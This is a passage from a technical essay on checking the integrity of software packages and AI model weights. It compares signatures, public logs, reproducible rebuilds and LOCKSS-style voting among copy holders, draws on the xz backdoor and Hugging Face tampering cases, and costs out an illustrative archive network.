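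Gossip works well when the operator deceives many people. If 1% of users see the false log and each compares roots with 20 others at random, a deceived user will almost certainly find a mismatch. It works badly when the operator deceives only one person, because an attacker who controls that person's network connection can block the comparison.

Witness cosigning moves the comparison earlier, before the user accepts a root. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw from a log. When the log's operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is correct. The user accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The signatures come with the root, so users can check them without contacting anyone else.

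Sigsum, a public log for software signatures, lets each user write the acceptance rule in a policy file. The file lists the witnesses and how many must sign, such as two out of three. The user can also group witnesses so that, for example, four run by the same company count as a single vote.

More than half of the witnesses must sign, so that any two sets of signers overlap, as in Byzantine agreement. If the threshold is seven out of ten, the operator needs at least four dishonest witnesses to get both histories accepted. If it is five out of ten, the operator needs none, because it can show one history to five honest witnesses and the other to the remaining five. However, a higher threshold makes it easier for outages to block anything new from being accepted, and with seven out of ten this happens when four witnesses go offline.

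Google's Chrome browser uses a simpler threshold for the certificates that identify websites. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs signed promises from at least two logs that they will publish it, and a longer-lived certificate needs three. At least two different organisations must run those logs.

Josefsson doesn't think Sigstore's reliance on a central log is a major problem, because monitors and witnesses can watch it. That argument is strong only if users require witnesses' signatures, and Red Hat's description of model verification includes the certificate and the log entry but no witness. Witnesses also don't examine what a log contains, so they will sign a root that covers a malicious model.

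### The Go checksum database

The Go programming language has used a log of this kind since 2019. When a developer's computer first downloads a version of a Go package, the Go software looks up the package's digest in a public database that Google runs. The software checks the inclusion proof, compares the digest with the download and saves the digest in the developer's project. All later downloads of that version must match the saved digest. The software also keeps the latest root it received and checks a consistency proof before accepting the next one.

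This lets people downloading a file for the first time check it against earlier digests. When an attacker rewrote the version tags of trivy-action in March 2026, build systems that fetched the code afresh had nothing to compare it with. A database like Go's would have held the original digests, and the altered downloads would have failed the check. Such a database would also help after a break-in at a model hub. Someone who first downloaded a model from Hugging Face in late July 2026 could have compared it with a digest logged in June, without having to find anyone who had an old copy.

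But the database accepts the first version it receives as correct. In 2025, the security company Socket described a malicious Go package whose name closely resembled that of a popular database library. The attacker published the malicious code in 2021, waited for Google's download service to save it, then changed the public repository to show clean code. For about three years, people who read the repository saw nothing wrong, while Go's software kept delivering the malicious version and confirming that its digest was correct.

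### Rebuilding from source

Signatures and logs establish which file a publisher released, but not whether the finished program came from the source code that people can read. To check that, someone else has to build the program again.

Ordinary builds often produce different bytes each time because the tools insert the date, a folder name or a list of files in whatever order the disk returns them. A reproducible build removes these differences or records the conditions that caused them, so the same source gives the same digest on another machine. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of the packages in version 12 of Debian, a major Linux distribution, were reproducible in Debian's continuous tests on ordinary PC processors.

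Those tests build each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compare the results. They show that a package can be reproduced, but a user also needs to know whether an outsider's build matches the copy on Debian's servers. The figure is also slightly dated, because Debian released version 13 in August 2025. Even at 96%, a computer with 2,000 typical packages would have about 80 that nobody could confirm in this way.

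Under a k-of-n rule, a user accepts a package only if at least k of n independent rebuilders obtain its digest. If the rule is three of five, an attacker has to compromise three rebuilders to get a false package accepted. If each rebuilder has an independent 5% chance of being under the attacker's control, the chance that at least three are is about 0.12%. An attacker could also block a good package by making three of the five report a wrong digest or none.

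Agreement among independent rebuilders is stronger evidence than agreement among mirrors, which may all have copied the same altered package. Rebuilders who start from clean source code will get a digest that doesn't match the altered package's. They can still all produce the same altered build if they share a compromised compiler, so they should use tools from different sources where they can.

### The xz backdoor

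In February 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz, a compression program that nearly every Linux system includes. On some systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a server remotely. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years and had gained the authority to publish releases. A malign LOCKSS peer uses a similar strategy when it votes correctly until its foothold is large enough.

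The backdoored release of xz Utils would have passed every check that relies on trusting the publisher. Jia Tan signed the files with a key the project had accepted, so the signature was valid. A public log would have recorded the malicious version's digest. Every mirror had the same file, so comparing copies would have shown no difference. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached several test versions of Linux distributions, but few stable ones.

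Rebuilding the program would have helped only if people had started from the right source. The project published its code in a public repository and in an archive prepared for each release, and distributions often build from the archive. Rebuilders who used the archive would all have produced the same backdoored program and confirmed one another's results.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed an extra file, a build script called build-to-host.m4. That alone wasn't suspicious, because release archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks. To find the added lines, a reviewer would have had to compare the script with the GNU project's standard version. Those lines began a process that extracted the backdoor from two files disguised as test data, one as a damaged file and the other as a valid one. Both files were also in the repository, so comparing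 it with the archive would not have flagged them.

A distribution that built from the repository would have got a working program without the backdoor, because the hidden code would have stayed unused in the test files. A k-of-n rule should therefore specify where rebuilders get their source code. If some use the repository and others use the archive, a difference between their results is a useful warning. An attacker could defeat this check by putting the whole backdoor in the repository, but would then have to hide the script from everyone who reads the code there.

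### Can anyone rebuild a trained model?

In principle, someone with the training data, code and settings could train a model again and compare digests, but almost no one can afford to do this for a large model. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of GPU time. At $2 per GPU-hour, one rebuild would cost about $62 million, and it would take about 80 days on 16,000 GPUs. Meta also released the weights without the training data, so outsiders couldn't attempt a rebuild.

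Repeating a training run probably wouldn't produce weights that match the published ones. Spoczynski and Melara list random processes, dependence on particular datasets and hardware-specific optimisations among the obstacles to reproducing a run. A publisher can record the random seeds, but arithmetic is harder to control. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding means the order can affect the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the last, so small differences can accumulate.

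Researchers have overcome this on a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate at higher precision than necessary, round the results and record the rounding decisions that another machine might make differently. An auditor who followed this record reproduced the training exactly on different types of Nvidia GPU. The larger of the two models they tested had 117 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many.

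An auditor could instead repeat only part of the training. If the laboratory saved the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points and the auditor reran ten randomly chosen intervals, the check would cost about $620,000 for the Llama example. It would expose a laboratory that had invented most of the record, but if someone had tampered with the weights during a single interval, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of choosing that interval. Even a perfect repeat would not reveal poisoned training data, because it would reproduce any harmful behaviour the data caused.

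Rebuilding is much more practical for the steps after training. Liu and Tsai had considerable success rebuilding quantised files, and in one case also reproduced the full-precision file exactly from the original developer's weights. They explain that a signature can't replace this check because the person who quantises a model is usually not the person who trained it, and can sign a tampered version as easily as an honest one. They propose that this person sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone can repeat it.

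### The four methods against the same attacks

The table assumes that users carry out each check properly and that the publisher signed and logged the original release.

| Event | Signature | Public log | Independent rebuild | Vote among holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered copy | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it at that holder's next poll |
| The same change in many copies | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Raises an alarm if the vote is divided, but fails if false copies dominate the sample |
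| A thief signs a false release with a stolen key | Fails | Exposes it if the publisher watches the log | Detects it if the source is clean | Detects a changed old release, but not a false new one |
| Someone corrupts the source before release | Fails | Fails, but preserves a record | Detects changes made during building or packaging, but not in the source itself | Fails |
| The publisher disappears | Still works if users have the key | Still works if someone keeps the log | Still works if the source and tools survive | Still works, and can replace lost copies |

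A signature is the best choice for detecting an ordinary altered download. Checking it requires computing only one hash and gives an immediate answer, while a poll on a terabyte model takes hours and requires ten or more other holders. A log adds little work and protects against much of the damage from a stolen key. Rebuilding takes the most work and is usually impossible for trained weights.

If a thief uses a stolen key to sign an altered version of an old release, polling other holders can reveal the change that a signature check would miss, because copies obtained before the theft will not match the new one. If the publisher logged the original digest, a user can find the same mismatch in the log without polling anyone. Polls are therefore most useful for the many models that nobody signed or logged when they came out.

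Public logs are also useful after a publisher closes. Its signatures remain valid, but someone else may be able to take over its identity. If a laboratory signed its models under an email address, somebody who later bought its expired domain could recreate the address and sign new files. Gan and Ghodsi describe a similar attack on datasets, in which the attacker buys an expired domain and changes the files people download from it. A cautious user could reject any signature logged after the laboratory closed.

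A 32-byte digest is enough to recognise the correct copy of a one-terabyte model, but neither a signature nor a log can restore the model if nobody has kept a correct copy.

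## Who holds copies of model weights, and how independent they are

A LOCKSS-style vote needs at least ten other copies of the same file. The holders must have obtained the file separately, have different administrators, and be willing to answer polls for years. Libraries met these conditions for journals. Each library was protecting journals it had paid for, and the LOCKSS programme also received grants from the Mellon Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and the Library of Congress.

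Nobody appears to have published a trial or working deployment of sampled voting on model weights, although a company could be running one privately. The nearest projects share models over BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it to people who want it. These projects check files against digests from Hugging Face rather than comparing different people's copies.

### Many downloads, few known holders

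Hugging Face is the main host for open models, partly because it stores public repositories for free, as its *Storage limits* page explains. By the end of July 2026, it had 2.96 million public model repositories, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a press account of the company's summer report. About 44,000 of them (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

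In its own spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put that last share at about half. Even if every model uploaded between the two reports had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two thirds, so the two reports probably use different counting methods. The spring report also says the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Models with few downloads may not have enough holders for a poll. If a model has 200 downloads, a poller can find ten voters only if more than one in 20 of those downloads left a separate, lasting copy. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of holders, even for popular models. AI World points out that the public count includes repeat downloads by the same user, some of them made to inflate a model's numbers.

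A model can have many downloads but few seeders, which are sources offering the complete file by torrent. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports 255.4 million downloads in July 2026 for the most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a 91 MB model that helps software compare sentences. Pirate Face, a site that lists torrents of Hugging Face models, showed seven seeders for it (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB model, had one seeder.

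Seeders are only a small share of holders, because most people who keep a model never share it by torrent. Large models may also have more holders than their download counts suggest. According to AI World, larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were very popular when researchers counted each user only once. Someone who downloads a huge file once presumably has more reason to keep it than a build system that fetches a small one every hour.

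Large models take much more space to store than journals do. In 2003, Maniatis and colleagues priced a library PC with three 180 GB disks, which together could not have held one copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Archives have the same problem on a larger scale. Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code, needs about 2 petabytes (2,000 TB) for its whole collection, according to its director, Di Cosmo (2025). *Soon the Only Legal AI Will Be the One Spying on You*, from the campaigning newsletter The Wise Wolf, says that the archive looked at backing up Hugging Face in 2025. It reportedly kept the 12 TB of code but ruled out the roughly 40 petabytes of weights. If that is right, the weights would need about 20 times as much space as everything Software Heritage holds.

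### Where the copies came from

Most known copies of model weights outside Hugging Face came from it. HF-Mirror, a free service for developers in China, mirrors the whole huggingface.co domain, and users switch to it by changing one setting. Companies can keep their own cached copies with Artifactory, a file store described in JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*. Pinokio offers an app that copies a model into the user's own Hugging Face account. This copy protects against the publisher deleting the original, but not against an intruder at Hugging Face.

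Other hubs include ModelScope, Kaggle and Civitai, according to 0dev's *torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading ai models*, an automated news summary. A copy on another hub is independent of Hugging Face only if the publisher uploaded it there separately. The table shows what a holder learns when its file matches each kind of copy.

| Copy | Usual source | What a match shows |
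|---|---|---|
| Synchronised mirror | Hugging Face, updated automatically | The holder has the file that Hugging Face serves now |
| Company cache | Hugging Face, on the day someone first requested the file | Hugging Face served the same file on that day |
| Torrent | Other people sharing it, starting from one Hugging Face version | The holder has the version in the torrent |
| Second account on Hugging Face | The first account | Very little, because one company runs both |
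| Separate upload to another hub | The publisher | Two hosts have the same file |

Torrents have an advantage over ordinary mirrors because a torrent's identifier depends on digests of all its pieces. The software therefore rejects an altered piece, and a changed model needs a new torrent, so people who share the old torrent keep the old file.

The person who creates a torrent may start from a bad copy. Pirate Face promises "the real weights, never a tampered copy" because each file must match the digest on Hugging Face. If an intruder had already changed both the file and its digest there, the torrent would spread the altered version and every check would pass.

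Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined a members-only torrent site that listed 33 models, totalling about 936 GB, on 30 November. The site requires every file to match a particular version on Hugging Face, and Park confirmed that all 33 entries did. The site counts each member as one copy, however many machines that member uses, and gives quadruple credit for sharing a model when only one copy is available. A polling network could use the same counting rule to limit duplicate votes and the same credit rule to reward people for keeping unpopular files.

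Holders also lose interest and stop sharing their copies. llama.garden, another torrent listing, lets users report models that nobody is sharing any more. To discourage false reports, the site first makes the user's computer do about ten seconds of calculation, a much lighter version of the proofs of effort in LOCKSS.

Copies downloaded from the same hub at different times can still help reveal tampering, because those saved before an intruder altered the file will differ from later ones.

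### Synchronised mirrors

A mirror that updates automatically destroys this evidence by overwriting its original copy with the altered one. Suppose an intruder alters a model on Hugging Face and a mirror checks for changes once a day. If a holder of the original polls the mirror every 90 days, the chance that its next poll comes before the mirror copies the altered file is at most 1 in 90. After that, the mirror's copy counts as a vote for the altered version.

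If 15 such mirrors take part, their votes show only what Hugging Face is serving, which the poller could have found out by downloading the file once. The mirrors are still useful when Hugging Face is offline or when the poller's own copy is corrupt.

One uploader of the malicious Hugging Face files described earlier published a model on 14 November 2026 that contained the malware but had no way to start it, according to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. The template that started it came in an update on 26 November. An automatic mirror would have replaced the dormant version with the active one. Anyone who had kept the first version could have seen that the template had changed, although their copy also contained the malware.

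Because the uploader owned the repository, this change looked like a normal update. Holders therefore need to treat each revision as a separate artifact and keep the earlier ones. Otherwise, a poll might compare different revisions and raise an alarm after every legitimate update.

Mirrors may also copy deletions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October Hugging Face removed a version of the GLM-5.3 model advertised for offensive hacking. The reason for removing it was obvious, but the case shows that one company decides what stays on the site. A network of independent holders would need to agree on its own removal rules, or its repairs could restore files that members had deleted on purpose.

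### Twenty voters and one hub

Suppose a university downloads a model in January, an intruder alters the hub's copy in June, and the university polls 20 other holders in July. The agreement threshold, D, is three.

If 12 of the 20 voters copied the altered version, only eight agree with the university, so the poll is inconclusive and the university raises an alarm. If 17 copied it, only three agree, and the university loses by a landslide. Although every voter is honest, the university then overwrites its good file with a copy from one of the 17, wins the recount 17 to three and raises no alarm.

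If these 21 holders are the whole network, the order of the polls matters. Initially, 17 copies are altered and four are good. If a holder of an altered copy polls first, it gets 16 agreeing votes and four dissenting ones, so it raises an alarm. But if the university polls first and overwrites its good copy, only three good copies remain. Holders of altered copies then win their polls by 17 to three, and holders of the remaining good copies lose theirs by at least 18 to two, so no alarm is raised. If each of the 21 holders is equally likely to poll first, the chance that one of the four with good copies does so, and the tampering stays silent, is 4 in 21, or 19%.

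Holders could reduce the danger by recording where and when they obtained each file. The university would then see that all 17 copies that differed from its own came from the same hub after June, while the three that matched were older. This pattern would point to a change at the hub. The software should count the 17 as one source, however many institutions run them, and flag the mismatch for a person to investigate.

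### Keeping the old file

A holder of model weights should not let a poll overwrite its copy. It can stop using the file, raise an alarm and keep the disputed version until someone has compared the copies. In the example with 17 altered copies, the four good ones would then survive whatever the order of the polls. The holders with altered copies would also get inconclusive results and raise alarms.

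LOCKSS repairs files automatically to save librarians work. If disk faults are as rare as they were in its test deployment, a network storing large weight files would need few manual repairs. The software can still download a replacement in advance if it stores the new file separately. The account that runs the polls should not be able to delete the old file, because an intruder who took over that account could then destroy the evidence of tampering.

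### Closed weights

A laboratory that keeps a model secret will normally run every copy itself. Suppose it has copies in five data centres and an intruder alters one. Comparing the copies' digests will reveal which one differs. But if an administrator sends an altered file to all five through the normal update system, the digests will all match.

Five copies are also too few for a LOCKSS quorum, and a vote adds little when the laboratory can compare each copy with a signed digest. To guard against its own administrators, the laboratory needs to keep that digest outside their control. An outside auditor could hold the digest without holding the model.

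The auditor could also check whether the laboratory still has the original file. Before release, the auditor picks 520 nonces, enough for weekly checks over ten years, and hashes the file with each one. For a 1 TB model, this takes about six days on one processor core at 1 GB per second, but the nonces and hashes take up only about 33 KB. The auditor then sends one nonce a week, and the laboratory has to hash the file with it to produce the matching answer.

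This works only if the administrators can't see the list, because otherwise they could save the answers. The calculation therefore has to run on a machine they don't control, even though that machine holds the secret weights. An administrator could also keep a clean copy for the auditor while customers use an altered one.

### The risk of theft

More copies make tampering easier to notice but give thieves more targets. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, a laboratory with one copy has a 2% risk of theft. With 11 copies, enough for one poller and the minimum quorum, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 20%. An attacker must alter many copies to tamper with most of the network, but stealing one copy is enough to expose the weights, and no repair can undo the theft.

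Outside companies that run or train models add to this risk. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that intruders at Fireworks, which does both, viewed some customers' unfinished model weights. It adds that the security company Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported break-ins in October 2026. Extra copies of open weights add almost no risk of this kind, because anyone can already download the model.

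The votes disclose very little. A nonce-based vote with a single hash is far too short to contain the weights, and nobody has a practical way to reconstruct them from it. A poller with its own copy learns whether the voter has the same file. Checking a vote requires a copy of the file or answers prepared in advance, so outsiders with neither can't use this method to verify anything about closed weights.

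A correct vote discloses that the voter has access to the model, which could help a thief choose a target. Votes that include a hash for each block reveal more, because a poller with last month's version could see which blocks the laboratory had changed since. Holders of closed weights should therefore send one hash for the whole file unless they need to locate a difference. A repair is much riskier than a vote because it sends actual weights.

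### An illustrative arrangement for open weights

The following network is an untested illustration. It has 15 members, few enough that each can query all the others rather than a sample. Suitable members would include libraries, university computing centres and organisations such as ENEA, the Italian research agency that hosts a Software Heritage mirror.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 15, each with its own administrators, and no more than three using the same cloud provider |
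| Files covered | 200 widely used releases averaging 100 GB, including their templates, settings and code |
| Old versions | Kept as separate artifacts, for a total of up to 40 TB at each institution |
| First copies | At least three institutions get each release directly from its publisher, and the others download it from Hugging Face on different days |
| Poll interval | 30 days for each artifact at each institution |
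| Quorum and threshold | Q = 11, D = 2 |
| Repairs | Only after staff at two institutions have compared the files |
| Alarms | One shared engineer working half time, with a named contact at each institution |

The network can lose contact with three institutions and still hold polls. If a fourth goes offline, each remaining member can reach only ten others, one short of a quorum. The engineer should therefore get a warning as soon as a third member stops responding.

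When one or two voters disagree with a poller, the poller tells those voters. Each model goes through 15 polls every 30 days, so an altered copy at one institution should produce a dissenting vote within about two days. If more than two voters disagree, the engineer contacts all the members, even after a landslide loss, which would trigger an automatic repair in LOCKSS.

The members also check Hugging Face, because most users get their files there. Each month they divide the 200 current releases among themselves and download them again. Each member downloads about 1.3 TB, which takes around three hours at 1 gigabit per second. If a fresh download differs from the stored copy of the same revision, the engineer contacts Hugging Face and the publisher, and warns users if neither can explain the difference.

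Each institution votes in 14 polls per artifact every month and repeats 14 votes when it counts the results of its own polling. That makes 28 hashes of its 40 TB collection each month, or about 13,400 TB of hashing a year. The next table is based on a hashing speed of 1 GB per second per processor core and round prices for storage, computing and staff.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | All 15 institutions |
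|---|---|---|
| Storage | 600 TB at $50 per TB | $30,000 |
| Hashing | 56,000 core-hours at $0.05 | $2,800 |
| Shared engineer | Half of $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | | $107,800 |

This comes to about $7,200 per institution, well below the top fee for the Global LOCKSS Network. The estimate leaves out network charges and the time each institution's staff would spend on alarms. Even if storage cost four times as much, the total would be under $200,000.

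The members would still have to choose the 200 releases. The 200 most downloaded would cover about half of all downloads, but many would be small models. Wallstreetcn reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads among models of known size, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Members concerned about misuse or sabotage of powerful models might include more of the large ones.

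Some publishers may upload a model only to Hugging Face. In that case, the three direct copies would not exist, and fifteen matching copies would prove only that Hugging Face served the same file each time a member downloaded it.
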